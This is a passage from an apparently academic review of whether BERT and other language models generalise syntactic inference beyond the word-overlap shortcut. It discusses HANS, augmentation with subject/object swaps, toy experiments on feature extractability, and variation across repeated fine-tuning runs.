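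ESIM averages 0.53 on withheld constructions, which is about chance, while SPINN averages 0.49 and DA 0.41. BERT and ESIM differ most on relative clauses and on clauses under verbs such as "said". BERT was the only one of the four models with pretraining, which may have given it some grammatical knowledge, although its architecture also differs from ESIM's.

The individual scores are uncertain because McCoy and colleagues report only one per model and construction, with no measure of spread. The 100 identically trained models in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* differed by up to fifty points on the non-entailed lexical overlap cases. A difference between 0.39 and 0.57 may therefore be due to chance, but one between 0.08 and 0.97 is harder to explain that way.

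### Look-alikes with the opposite label

Some of the zeros occurred because the training data contained pairs that looked like the withheld ones but had the opposite label. When McCoy and colleagues withheld the entailed passives, they left in the non-entailed ones, so every added pair with a passive premise was labeled non-entailment. BERT then gave that label to all the entailed passives too. McCoy and colleagues call such withheld cases adversarial, including the non-entailed conjunctions. The table extends the idea to other withheld constructions, using the printed examples.

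| Withheld pair | Right answer | Similar pair in training, with the opposite label | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors were supported by the tourists. / The tourists supported the authors. | Follows | The senators were helped by the managers. / The senators helped the managers. | 0.00 |
| The senators were helped by the managers. / The senators helped the managers. | Does not follow | The authors were supported by the tourists. / The tourists supported the authors. | 0.00 |
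| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. / The presidents saw the tourists. | Does not follow | The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors. / The secretaries saw the actors. | 0.08 |
| The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors. / The secretaries saw the actors. | Follows | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. / The presidents saw the tourists. | 1.00 |
| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. / The banker ran. | Follows | Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. / The actors presented the doctors. | 0.03 |
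| The actor and the professor shouted. / The professor shouted. | Follows | The managers near the scientist shouted. / The scientist shouted. | 0.38 |
| The managers near the scientist shouted. / The scientist shouted. | Does not follow | The actor and the professor shouted. / The professor shouted. | 0.39 |

All four models scored zero on both kinds of withheld passive. These scores are weak evidence about whether BERT understands passives, because a model that knew the grammar perfectly could still learn from this training set that every passive premise has the same answer.

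Among the conjunctions, a look-alike did harm when the word it shared with the withheld construction occurred with only one label. With the non-entailed conjunctions withheld, every remaining construction with "and" in the premise was labelled entailment, so the word alone predicted the label, and BERT accepted 92 per cent of the wrong hypotheses. With the entailed conjunctions withheld instead, "and" still occurred with both labels, because the subsequence cases include entailed pairs with premises like "The actor and the professor shouted". BERT then got every withheld conjunction right.

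Resemblance to entailed constructions may also explain why BERT did so badly on two of the three garden-path constructions in HANS, whose openings lead readers to misparse them. The three are NP/S ("The managers heard the secretary resigned"), MV/RR ("The senators paid in the office danced") and NP/Z ("Before the actors presented the doctors arrived"). When McCoy and colleagues withheld one of these, the other two stayed in the training data, yet BERT scored only 0.10 on NP/S and 0.07 on MV/RR. In both, the hypothesis is the opening of the premise, as it is in most of the entailed subsequence constructions. On NP/Z, where the hypothesis starts after the first word, BERT scored 0.57.

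Language models can transfer between these constructions on a different task, predicting reading times. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on one garden-path construction at a time and compares the slowdowns they predict with those of human readers. Fine-tuning on MV/RR alone raised the predicted slowdown from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds on NP/S and from 18.1 to 48.9 on NP/Z. This makes it less likely that the three constructions are unrelated for a language model, though predicting reading times does not require judging what a sentence entails.

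### Constructions withheld with both labels

The training data left out both the entailed and non-entailed versions of seven constructions. These constructions give a fairer test because a model cannot reuse the answer it learned for the opposite version, and because BERT's accuracy can be averaged across the two labels, as is done here.

| Withheld in both versions | Non-entailed, before → after | Entailed, before → after | Two-label average, before → after |
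|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases (lexical overlap) | 0.25 → 0.97 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.62 → 0.98 |
| Relative clauses (lexical overlap) | 0.18 → 0.84 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.58 → 0.92 |
| Adverbs: "probably" / "certainly" | 0.08 → 0.84 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 0.54 → 0.90 |
| Joined clauses: "or" / "and" | 0.01 → 0.44 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.50 → 0.72 |
| Clause under a verb: "said" / "remembered" | 0.22 → 0.98 | 0.99 → 0.43 | 0.60 → 0.70 |
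| Clause outside: "unless" / "although" | 0.00 → 0.17 | 1.00 → 0.97 | 0.50 → 0.57 |
| Clause under a preposition: "unless" / "because" | 0.50 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.52 |

Two of the high scores in the first table look less impressive alongside the results for valid hypotheses. BERT scored 1.00 on clauses under "if" and "unless", but it also rejected 97 per cent of the valid hypotheses under words such as "because". It was rejecting nearly everything, perhaps because the NP/Z pairs had taught it that a clause right after a sentence-initial "before" is not entailed. It was only somewhat better at distinguishing "said" from "remembered" than it had been.

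BERT's most convincing success with constructions left out of training was on sentences that begin with an adverb. "Probably the artists saw the authors" and "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager" have the same structure, and no other HANS construction begins with an adverb. BERT still rejected 84 per cent of the hypotheses after adverbs like "probably" and accepted 96 per cent after adverbs like "certainly". McCoy and colleagues suggest that the other constructions trained BERT not to accept every clause in the premise, and so to use the adverb. This fits the data-gap explanation, since BERT must have been able to distinguish "probably" from "certainly" before it was trained on any HANS-like data. But that distinction concerns word meaning, whereas the dispute over the subject/object swap is about grammar.

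### How far a withheld score can be trusted

BERT went from 0.00 to 1.00 on subject/object swaps although the added data contained none, which looks like the clearest success with grammar. In the same experiment, BERT got only 20 per cent of the restated relative clauses right, which were also left out of the added data. In one such example, the premise is "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager" and the valid hypothesis is "The judges saw the athlete".

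The shallow word-order rule that may explain part of the gains from swapped sentences accounts for both results. Judging by the printed templates, the restated relative clause is the only entailed HANS construction that pairs an active premise with a reordered hypothesis. Without that construction, a model could reject every reordered active sentence and always be right on the added data. ESIM and SPINN, which were not pretrained, showed the same pattern, scoring 1.00 on the swaps and 0.23 on the restated clauses.

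A high score on a withheld construction shows that a model is using something more general than a stored template, but not what that is. Most HANS constructions closely resemble another. If the two have the same label, a shallow resemblance can lead the model to the right answer, and if they have opposite labels, it can lead to the wrong one. For example, the lexical overlap cases with prepositional phrases and those with relative clauses both include non-entailed examples in which the hypothesis reorders the premise. If only one of these constructions is withheld, the model can still learn the same shortcut from the other.

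Low scores are just as hard to interpret. BERT's score of zero on passives would be evidence of a limit in the model only if the training data had contained either no passives or passives with both labels. A more informative experiment would withhold whole families of constructions, such as everything with a reordered hypothesis, and test on pairs where the surface cue and the grammar imply different labels.

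### Comparatives from another test set

McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on sentences that were more different from the HANS templates, using a 2018 set of comparisons by Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues. In one pair, the premise is that a famous and arrogant cat is not more nasty than a dog with glasses in a white dress, and in the hypothesis the cat and the dog are swapped. Unlike HANS, this set contains comparatives. Its vocabulary is also different, and many of its sentences are absurd, while those in HANS are plausible.

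This time BERT was trained on all thirty subcases. The added data raised its accuracy from 0.28 to 0.73 on short comparisons where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise, but only from 0.26 to 0.33 on long ones. The short-pair figures happen to equal BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap cases before and after the subject/object swaps of Min and colleagues, but both the training data and the test sentences were different.

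BERT still classified every entailed comparison correctly, short or long, so the gain did not come from a general tendency to predict non-entailment. This makes it better evidence of transfer than most of the scores on withheld constructions. However, swapping the two things compared is much like swapping subject and object, and a rule against reordered hypotheses would help with both.

The long pairs are the main problem for an optimistic interpretation. A person who understood that the order of comparison matters would apply this to long sentences too, perhaps with more mistakes, but BERT improved by only seven points on them. McCoy and colleagues suppose that the added data helped more with short pairs because most HANS sentences are short. Min and colleagues interpret the result as overfitting to superficial properties of the added data.

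### Varying one property at a time

Length, vocabulary and construction all differed between HANS and the comparisons, so the cause of the weak transfer is uncertain. Rozen and colleagues designed their study to separate such properties. They chose premises from MNLI and replaced at least four phrases in each with blanks to make a template. Crowdworkers filled each blank in six ways, and a program combined the answers into hundreds of sentences per template. The study used 28 templates for dative alternation ("baked him a cake" or "baked a cake for him") and 30 for numerical reasoning with "more than" and "less than".

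This let them control what differed between the training and test pairs:

- **Syntactic complexity.** A simple template had fewer than 16 words, with the dative verb or the number near the top of the parse tree. A complex one had more than 25 words, with the verb or number deeply embedded.
- **The verb.** They kept the templates fixed and replaced the dative verb with one that had not appeared in the fine-tuning pairs.
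- **The range of numbers.** They trained BERT on numbers from 30 to 49, then tested it on the same range, on 60 to 79 and on 200 to 299.

| Task | Difference between training and test pairs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dative alternation | New templates of every complexity | Accuracy on contradictions rises from about 2% to 90% |
| Dative alternation | New verb | Little or no loss |
| Dative alternation | Trained on complex, tested on simple | Little or no loss |
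| Dative alternation | Trained on simple, tested on complex | Clearly worse than training on complex sentences |
| Numerical reasoning | New templates of every complexity | Good accuracy after about 10,000 examples |
| Numerical reasoning | Different complexity | Within 3.2 points after 3,000 examples |
| Numerical reasoning | Different range of numbers | Under 70% after 20,000 examples |

On dative alternation, BERT generalised well to new verbs but needed complex training sentences to do well on complex test sentences. With MNLI alone, it had labelled 4.2 per cent of the contradictions correctly in simple sentences and 0.4 per cent in complex ones. The transfer to new verbs fits the data-gap explanation, since BERT applied what it had learned to verbs it had seen only in pretraining or in MNLI. The weaker transfer to complex sentences is a reason to doubt that BERT learned the alternation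 itself, and Rozen and colleagues conclude that it did not learn the alternation separately from the positions of the objects in the sentence.

Numerical reasoning showed the opposite pattern. Sentence structure hardly mattered, probably because the premise and hypothesis are identical except for the number and the words just before it, so a model can ignore the rest. BERT's accuracy did depend on the range of numbers it was trained on. On other ranges, it stayed above the one-third expected from guessing among three labels but was far from perfect. Results were almost the same for numbers from 1,000 to 9,999 as for numbers from 200 to 299.

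### Learning a dataset instead of a phenomenon

By Liu and colleagues' reasoning, MNLI would be at fault for BERT's failures on both datives and numbers, because BERT recovered on both when the test templates were a random mixture. Rozen and colleagues object that this shows only that BERT can learn the particular dataset, and that showing it has learned the phenomenon also requires testing it on examples of the same phenomenon from a different distribution. After running such tests, they still blamed MNLI for the failures on datives, with a qualification about complex sentences, but attributed the failures on numbers to an inherent weakness of the model.

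In the range experiment, BERT was fine-tuned only on numbers from 30 to 49, so its failure on 65 or 250 could come from a gap in the fine-tuning data, just as its failure on HANS could come from a gap in MNLI. Only training on a wide spread of numbers, with some ranges left out, could distinguish a data gap from a limitation of the model. The experiment is still strong evidence against the claim that BERT could already compare numbers and needed fine-tuning only to signal that the task requires it. A model with that ability should not have needed separate training for each range.

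Plain fine-tuning on numbers also lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by up to 6.5 per cent, a drop that Rozen and colleagues play down. When accuracy on the original test set falls substantially, Liu and colleagues do not attribute recovery on the challenge set to a gap in the training data.

The objection applies to HANS as well. A model that recovered after training on a handful of HANS examples would still need testing on longer, less uniform sentences before anyone could say it had learned what relative clauses contribute to inference. The long comparisons come closest to such a test, and BERT largely failed them.

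### The same objection in later work

Chen and Gao (2022), in *Curriculum*, applied Rozen and colleagues' test to 36 kinds of inference, from coreference to deductive logic. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, already trained on four inference datasets including MNLI, on between 10 and 1,000 examples per label. It reached high accuracy on about 64 per cent of the kinds, which would count as data gaps under plain inoculation. But on a third of all 36, a model that saw only the hypotheses also did well, so success there may not have required any inference.

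They then split each dataset into easy and hard halves. An example counts as easy if a model that sees it predicts the label much better than a model given a blank input. RoBERTa did well in every combination of training and test halves on only 22.2 per cent of the phenomena, and failed to generalise between the halves on 58.3 per cent. It had reached 90.9 per cent on relational knowledge after inoculation. On the split data for that phenomenon, it scored 83 per cent when trained and tested on easy examples and 98 per cent when trained and tested on hard ones, but 38 per cent when trained on easy examples and tested on hard ones, and 53 per cent the other way round.

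The test may be harsher than it looks, because splitting examples by difficulty can put those with a helpful cue in one half and those with a misleading cue in the other, much as withholding one kind of passive does in HANS. A model would then learn the wrong cue whichever half it trained on, and some of the failures would come from the split. Still, inoculation scores did not predict generalization, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on them alone.

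Larger models have shown the same weakness with look-alikes. In *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning*, Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025) fine-tuned two open models of about eight billion parameters each, Llama and Mistral, on template-generated pairs for eight English constructions. In the resultative, as in "She hammered the metal flat", the metal becomes flat because of the hammering. The depictive has the same word pattern, but its adjective describes a state during the action rather than a result of it. In "A famous emperor buried scholars alive", the scholars were already alive when they were buried.

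The models were tested on two handwritten sets. On the first, which tests the meaning of the trained constructions, Llama improved from 57 to 66 per cent and Mistral from 49 to 63. On the second, which uses look-alikes such as the depictive, Llama went from 33 to 39 per cent and Mistral from 36 to 37, hardly better than guessing. GPT-4o, given three solved examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning, went from 88 to 91 per cent on the first set and from 64 to 65 on the second.

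Mackintosh and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of a fundamental limit on abstraction, but the training pairs may be partly responsible. Many of the 100 pairs they checked were trivial, because the entailed hypothesis nearly repeated the premise and the contradiction depended on one word of opposite meaning. A model hardly needs to learn what a construction means to label such pairs correctly.

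A good score on HANS itself is open to the same doubt. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 language models on up to 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI and tracked their accuracy on seven other test sets during training. They removed the part of each score that ordinary accuracy on the training task could predict, then checked whether the remainders were correlated across test sets. They found no consistent pattern, and the same two test sets could be positively correlated in one model and negatively in another.

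PAWS, one of the other test sets, also consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words. After training on MNLI, the largest OPT model scored 59.3 per cent on HANS and 48.6 on PAWS, while the largest OLMo2 model scored 61.5 and 66.9. Guessing would score 50 on either test. The models' scores are all low and vary by several points between runs, so the study is better evidence about models that barely resist the heuristics than about a model that does well on HANS.

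## Controlled experiments with artificial features

A few hundred counterexamples changed BERT's answers on some constructions but had little effect on others. Two quantities that are hard to measure in MNLI could explain the difference. One is how reliably the overlap shortcut predicts the label, which the MNLI counts don't fully capture because they leave out partial overlap. The other is how hard it is for the model to detect the grammar. Researchers can set the first and measure the second in artificial data.

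### Strong and weak features

Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, replaced sentences with sequences of ten numbers. A sequence is labeled 1 if it has a strong feature and 0 otherwise. In training, the strong feature usually appears with a weak feature, which is the number 2 anywhere in the sequence. The weak feature stands in for lexical overlap and the strong feature for grammar.

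In one version, the strong feature is a pair of identical adjacent numbers. The table shows the four possible kinds of sequence, shortened to five numbers, and the closest counterpart of each in natural language inference.

| Features present | Sequence | Label | Number in the starting mix | Counterpart in inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 11 12 2 2 4 | 1 | 100,000 | Entailed pair with overlap |
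| Neither | 11 12 7 5 4 | 0 | 100,000 | Non-entailed pair without overlap |
| Weak only | 11 2 7 5 4 | 0 | 0 | Non-entailed pair with overlap, such as a subject/object swap |
| Strong only | 11 7 7 5 4 | 1 | 0 | Entailed pair without overlap |

In the starting mix, a model that answers 1 whenever it sees a 2 is always right. If the researchers add 2,000 weak-only sequences, this shortcut fails on 2,000 of 202,000 examples, about 1 per cent, and is still right on 98 per cent of the sequences that contain a 2. The strong feature remains right on all of them. The researchers can then test whether the model switches from the shortcut to the strong feature.

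Jha and colleagues added weak-only and strong-only sequences in every combination of ten amounts of each, ranging from 0 to 100,000. They trained a small recurrent network without pretraining on each mixture, usually three times, for a total of 1,191 models across four strong features. The test set had 10,000 sequences of each kind and used a separate vocabulary, so a model could not succeed by memorising particular pairs of adjacent symbols.

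### Measuring how hard a feature is to extract

The four strong features differ in extractability, which is how easily a model can detect a feature in its input. Jha and colleagues measured this with minimum description length. A classifier learns to detect the feature from a small block of examples, predicts the labels of the next block, learns from that block too, and so on. Each uncertain or wrong prediction adds bits to the description length, because someone who had only the predictions would need that many extra bits to recover the true labels. A feature that the classifier learns to detect quickly therefore has a short description length. The table gives the larger of the two components that they report.

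| Strong feature | Example | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a 1 | 2 4 11 1 4 | 280 |
| Starts with a repeated number | 2 2 11 12 4 | 80,000 |
| First number equals last | 2 4 11 12 2 | 120,000 |
| Identical neighbours anywhere | 11 12 2 2 4 | 250,000 |

These figures are more reliable as a ranking than as measurements. Sending the classifier's 200,000 labels at one bit each would take 200,000 bits, so 250,000 bits is worse than using no classifier. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, attribute such excesses to overfitting on the small early blocks. Their own measurements with a similar network also rank the two hardest features in the opposite order.

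### Hard features blunt the effect of counterexamples

When the strong feature was a 1 anywhere in the sequence, the model learned to rely on it alone even when the training set of 200,000 contained only ten weak-only sequences, one for every 10,000 "both" sequences. When the strong feature was a pair of identical neighbours, equal numbers of "both" and weak-only sequences were not enough. The model stopped using the 2 to predict label 1, but it used the repeated number properly only in some runs with a very large number of strong-only sequences.

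Averaged over all four features, adding weak-only sequences clearly raised accuracy on weak-only test sequences (regression coefficient 0.37) but had no detectable effect on strong-only ones (0.03). For the two features of medium difficulty, it also raised strong-only accuracy somewhat, but the effect on weak-only accuracy was more than three times as large.

Compression offers one explanation for the trade-off between difficulty and the number of counterexamples. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats a learner as if it were minimizing the length of a description of its data, including both a rule and its exceptions. A simple shortcut gives the shorter description while it has few exceptions, but each further counterexample lengthens that description.

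By a rough calculation, listing the 2,000 exceptions among the 102,000 toy sequences that contain a 2 takes about 14,000 bits. That is far more than learning "contains a 1" takes, which is about as simple as the shortcut itself, and far less than the 80,000 bits for a repeated number at the start. Listing the exceptions would not take 80,000 bits until there were about 21,000 of them, and it would take less than 250,000 bits even with as many counterexamples as supporting cases. The network need not follow this arithmetic exactly, but its behaviour on the easiest and hardest features is consistent with it.

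### Small doses can hurt first

Counterexamples did not always help. When Jha and colleagues added up to about 2,000 strong-only sequences, roughly 1 per cent of the training data, accuracy rose on strong-only and "both" sequences but stayed flat or fell on weak-only and "neither" sequences. A model could produce this pattern without learning the strong feature, by predicting 1 more often when a sequence contains no 2.

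To check this, they compared how often the model answered 1 on strong-only sequences and on "neither" sequences. Neither kind contains a 2, so a model that looked only for the 2 would treat them alike. The difference stayed flat up to about 2,000 added sequences and then grew, so the model must have begun to use the strong feature at that point. The two-label average serves the same purpose on HANS.

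When about 1 per cent of the training data was strong-only sequences, adding weak-only ones sometimes lowered accuracy. Jha and colleagues suspect that the model had switched to a new shortcut, such as particular pairs of neighbouring numbers, that worked in training but failed on the new vocabulary. They inferred this from the pattern of errors and did not identify the shortcut inside the model.

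On the two hardest features, adding weak-only counterexamples eventually gave the model perfect accuracy on every kind of sequence except strong-only ones, probably because it learned to require both a 2 and the strong feature. HANS could not reveal the same fault in BERT, because every HANS hypothesis consists of words from its premise, so all its pairs are "both" or weak-only cases. A model could learn to use grammar only when the overlap is complete and still do well on all of HANS.

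### No effect without the strong feature on its own

For identical neighbours, Jha and colleagues show that no number of weak-only sequences improved accuracy on the strong-only test when the training data contained only 0 or 10 strong-only sequences. If identical neighbours never occur without a 2 in training, the rules "identical neighbours" and "identical neighbours and a 2" both give the right label on every training example, so adding weak-only sequences cannot separate the two rules.

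The experiment had a single shortcut and a single correct feature, whereas real sentences have many of both. It also used only one starting size, 200,000 sequences, so it cannot show whether the turning point near 2,000 depends on the number of counterexamples or on their share of the data. The most important difference from BERT is that the network had no pretraining.

### What extractability predicts for pretrained models

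Probing studies had found that a classifier can recover from BERT's representations who did what to whom, with over 90 per cent accuracy. Lovering and colleagues asked why a model with this information would nevertheless follow word overlap. Their hypothesis is that the choice depends on how easy the strong feature is to extract relative to the weak one, and on how much evidence the training data provide against the weak one. They express relative extractability as

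relative extractability = description length of the weak feature ÷ description length of the strong feature

A ratio above 1 means the strong feature is the easier of the two. For the toy features, the ratio was about 1.3 for "contains a 1" and at most 0.002 for the other three.

Lovering and colleagues then tested models on English sentences, using acceptability judgments rather than inference. In one task, the strong feature is subject-verb agreement and the weak feature is a singular noun before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features, while "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" has only the weak one and is ungrammatical. They built 20 such pairings from three areas of grammar, started with 2,000 training sentences for each, and varied the share of sentences with only the weak feature from 0 to 50 per cent.

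For each pair of features, they recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which a model reached an almost perfect score. The rank correlation between this share and relative extractability was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. The easier the strong feature was to extract, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. When it was easier to extract than the other feature, the models often needed none, even if both features predicted the training labels perfectly.

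The result gives only an ordering, so nobody can calculate from a description length that BERT needs, say, 400 examples of a construction. Lovering and colleagues also note that they have not shown extractability to be the cause. That would require making a feature easier to extract before fine-tuning and checking whether the model then needs fewer counterexamples. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same preference in GPT-2 models that learned from rewards, so it does not seem to be limited to training on labelled sentences.

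### Representing a feature and preferring it

Pretraining can teach a model to represent a linguistic feature without teaching it to prefer that feature over a surface one. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied this difference in *Learning Which Features Matter* by pretraining RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and comparing them with the public RoBERTa-base, which had seen about 30 billion. They built 20 classification tasks in which a linguistic feature and a surface feature predicted the label equally well. For example, all the positive sentences might have a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contain the word "the". The test sentences came from different templates, and only the linguistic feature predicted their labels.

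Models with little pretraining could learn the linguistic feature when nothing competed with it, but relied on the surface feature when both were available. Only RoBERTa-base relied on the linguistic one instead with some regularity. Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1, 0.3 or 1 per cent of the training data with sentences that contradicted the surface feature. Models with more pretraining generally needed fewer of these sentences, and RoBERTa-base needed few or none.

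This is close to the data-gap explanation, because models learn the information early and can start using it after a small amount of additional data. It also shows that the amount needed depends on the model. A model that fails to recover after 100 counterexamples may have the feature but be strongly biased toward something else. The comparison with RoBERTa-base is less controlled than the one among the smaller models, because RoBERTa-base was pretrained on news and web pages as well as encyclopedia articles and books.

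### Why 405 swaps could be enough

Min and colleagues added swaps amounting to about 0.1 per cent of MNLI, well below the 1 per cent at which the toy models were still exchanging one shortcut for another. But the two percentages aren't comparable, because half the toy sequences contain the weak feature, while only about 1 in 160 MNLI pairs has complete overlap. The relevant quantity is the ratio of cases that support the shortcut to cases that contradict it. In MNLI that ratio is about 8 to 1, and 405 swaps lower it to about 3 to 1. Reaching the same ratio in the toy data would take about 31,000 counterexamples.

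MNLI also does not meet the condition under which augmentation had no effect, because nearly all of its entailed pairs have at least one hypothesis word that is missing from the premise. It is unknown how many of these pairs help a model learn grammar, since the model can probably label many of them from partial overlap or related words.

If BERT can easily extract subject and object, that would explain the rest. Nobody seems to have measured how easily models extract grammatical role compared with word overlap in NLI, but BERT's behaviour puts limits on the difference. If roles were as easy to extract as overlap, the few structural counterexamples already in MNLI should have helped a lot, but without augmentation BERT failed most subject/object swaps. If roles were as hard to extract as identical neighbours were for the toy network, 405 swaps could not have brought perfect accuracy. Grammatical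 roles are probably available to BERT but somewhat harder to extract than word overlap.

The toy results also support a less favourable reading. BERT may have moved partly to the word-order rule, which is probably easier to extract than grammatical roles. Jha and colleagues similarly suspect that their models learned a new shortcut when few examples were added. Their advice to test all four kinds of example, not just the kind that was added, applies here because performance fell on entailed pairs.

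Passives might differ for two reasons. The first is that the roles are probably harder to extract. In an active sentence the doer usually comes before the verb, so position alone nearly gives the role, but in a passive the model has to combine position with "by" and a form of "be". The work on pretrained models predicts that a model needs more counterexamples when a feature is harder to extract, and the swaps supplied none for passives. The second likely cause is the word-order shortcut, because difficulty alone would not make BERT start rejecting correct restatements of passives.

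The two causes could act together, since a model may rely on the shortcut more when the feature is hard to extract. An experiment could separate them by measuring the description length of grammatical roles in active and passive sentences, then adding increasing numbers of passives with both labels to the training set.

### How far disambiguating data carries

*Sometimes less is more* (2026) uses the same two variables as the toy experiments but calls them predictivity, the probability that a feature agrees with the label, and availability, how easily a model extracts and uses the feature. Its artificial features are parities, which depend on whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A longer string makes the feature less available.

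Tülu 3, an open language model, had learned to write "I hope it is correct" in answers to two-part mathematics questions. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) varies the share of counterexamples in Tülu 3's training data. When the fine-tuning data had no answers with the phrase, the model never used it. Adding answers without the phrase changed how often it appeared. The model seems to reproduce the proportion in its training data, whereas the toy networks moved from one rule to another. However, the phrase is a habit of style, and no harder feature competes with it.

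In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (October 2026), Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues examine whether evidence for a grammatical rule in one language affects what a model learns in another. They use subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "Dogs on the donkey play the cello". A model that follows the hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject, "dogs", while one that follows a linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun, "donkey". Sentences without an intervening noun fit both rules.

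They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on 50 million tokens of English, German, Russian or Japanese. Half of this text consisted of sentences that support the hierarchical rule, except in the control condition. They then froze every layer except the word embeddings and continued training on 50 million tokens of English that fitted both rules. The table shows how many percentage points the supporting sentences added to accuracy on an English agreement test where guessing scores 50%. "Shared" tokens (words or pieces of words) have the same identity in both stages of training.

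| First language | All common tokens shared | 1,000 tokens shared | No tokens shared | First-language text made up of the 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +5.45 | +5.76 | +0.79 | 59% |
| German | +1.68 | +2.69 | +0.77 | 39% |
| Russian | +1.04 | +1.64 | +0.14 | 23% |
| Japanese | +0.53 | +0.13 | −0.26 | 13% |

Transfer was small even with all tokens shared, where the top score was 61.5 per cent. It nearly disappeared when the two stages shared no tokens, even when both were English and only the tokens' identities differed. Yamaguchi and colleagues call 1,000 shared tokens a minimal bridge, but these tokens made up over half of the English text, so the overlap was large. The gains follow the same order as both the coverage in the last column and the languages' distance from English, and four languages are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

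The effect is also less certain on natural sentences. On a second test, with only 130 items, the gain was reliable only for English, and the German estimate was negative. The supporting text also had longer sentences and more embedded clauses than the control text, so the models could have learned from those differences as well as from agreement. Because the supporting text made up half of the first corpus, the study shows the effect of a large amount of evidence but not of a small amount.

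A model may apply a structural rule to new sentences partly because they contain words it has already seen with that rule. Min and colleagues did not control for this in their HANS experiments, since BERT had learned its vocabulary in pretraining and the HANS verbs also occur in MNLI. They showed transfer from swapped MNLI sentences to HANS across differences in construction and style, but did not test transfer to unfamiliar words.

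## Repeated training runs and the inside of the models

BERT does not always learn the same rule from the same training set. Two runs that differ only in random details can label MNLI pairs almost identically and still give opposite answers on a subject/object swap. This variation limits what we can conclude from a recovery score. Because the runs are so similar otherwise, they are also useful for studying what inside a model separates a heuristic answer from a syntactic one.

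### One hundred runs from the same starting point

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and went through the same examples three times. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT that turns its output into a label.

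All 100 runs scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on MNLI's development set. On average, two runs agreed on 93.1 per cent of the labels. Of the 9,815 sentence pairs, 6,526 were labelled correctly in every run and 526 were labelled incorrectly in every run. On the subject/object swap cases in HANS, accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 per cent. The table gives the spread for the non-entailed lexical overlap cases.

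| Construction | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject/object swap | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Prepositional phrase | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Relative clause | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Conjunction | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Passive | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All five | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

For the other groups of HANS cases, the standard deviation was 0.04 or less. Accuracy on the entailed lexical overlap cases stayed between 0.93 and 0.98, so the better runs did not simply reject more hypotheses of every kind.

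Every run started with the same pretrained BERT, so all had the information about word order that let one run reach 66 per cent on the swap without any added examples. Missing information therefore cannot explain why others scored zero. A limit of the model remains possible for the passives, because no run got more than 4 per cent of them right.

### Why MNLI leaves the choice open

McCoy, Min and Linzen think the variation comes from many local minima, parameter settings where any small change increases the model's error on the training data. If many minima fit MNLI equally well but treat syntax differently, the starting weights and the order of examples determine which one a run reaches.

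Little in MNLI pushes a run toward one solution over another, because complete counterexamples to the lexical overlap heuristic are rare, about seven in a development set of this size. All 100 runs misclassified one pair with high overlap, in which the premise describes a man who leaves a horse called Whitebelly behind and borrows another, Gray Cloud, from his uncle, and the hypothesis swaps the two horses.

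McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest two ways to reduce the variation. One is to use models with stronger inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some solutions over others. The other is to make the training data cover more constructions, so that fewer minima fail on them. Min and colleagues' swapped sentences are a small example of the second approach. With 405 of them in the training data, the fifteen runs averaged 1.00 on the swap, which leaves almost no room for differences between runs.

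### What a handful of runs can show

A single run is poor evidence about a training set. McCoy and colleagues (2019) reported zero accuracy on subject/object swaps from one run, but the average run gets about a fifth of the swaps right. The standard deviation across runs is 0.12 on the non-entailed lexical overlap cases, so two runs can differ by 0.3 through chance alone.

If augmented models vary as much as plain ones, even the average of five runs has a margin of error of about ±0.11, and two such averages need to differ by about 0.15 before the difference is meaningful. The gain from 0.28 to 0.73 reported by Min and colleagues easily meets this standard. When they kept the original premise, passives surprisingly beat swaps, 0.54 to 0.44, but that difference could be due to chance.

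The inoculation method has another problem, because the starting score appears twice in the formula for the share of the gap closed. Suppose two runs both reach 80 per cent on the lexical overlap cases, averaged over the two labels, and the original test score is 84. If one run started at 52 and the other at 74, the first has closed 88 per cent of its gap and the second 60 per cent. Those starting scores are roughly what the worst and best of the 100 runs would have. A recovery curve therefore needs several separately fine-tuned models as starting points, as well as several samples of challenge examples.

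Some single-run results fall outside the range of the 100 runs. When McCoy and colleagues withheld the non-entailed conjunctions from their HANS-like training data, BERT scored 0.08 on them, lower than in any of those runs. Its score of 1.00 on withheld swaps is also far outside the range.

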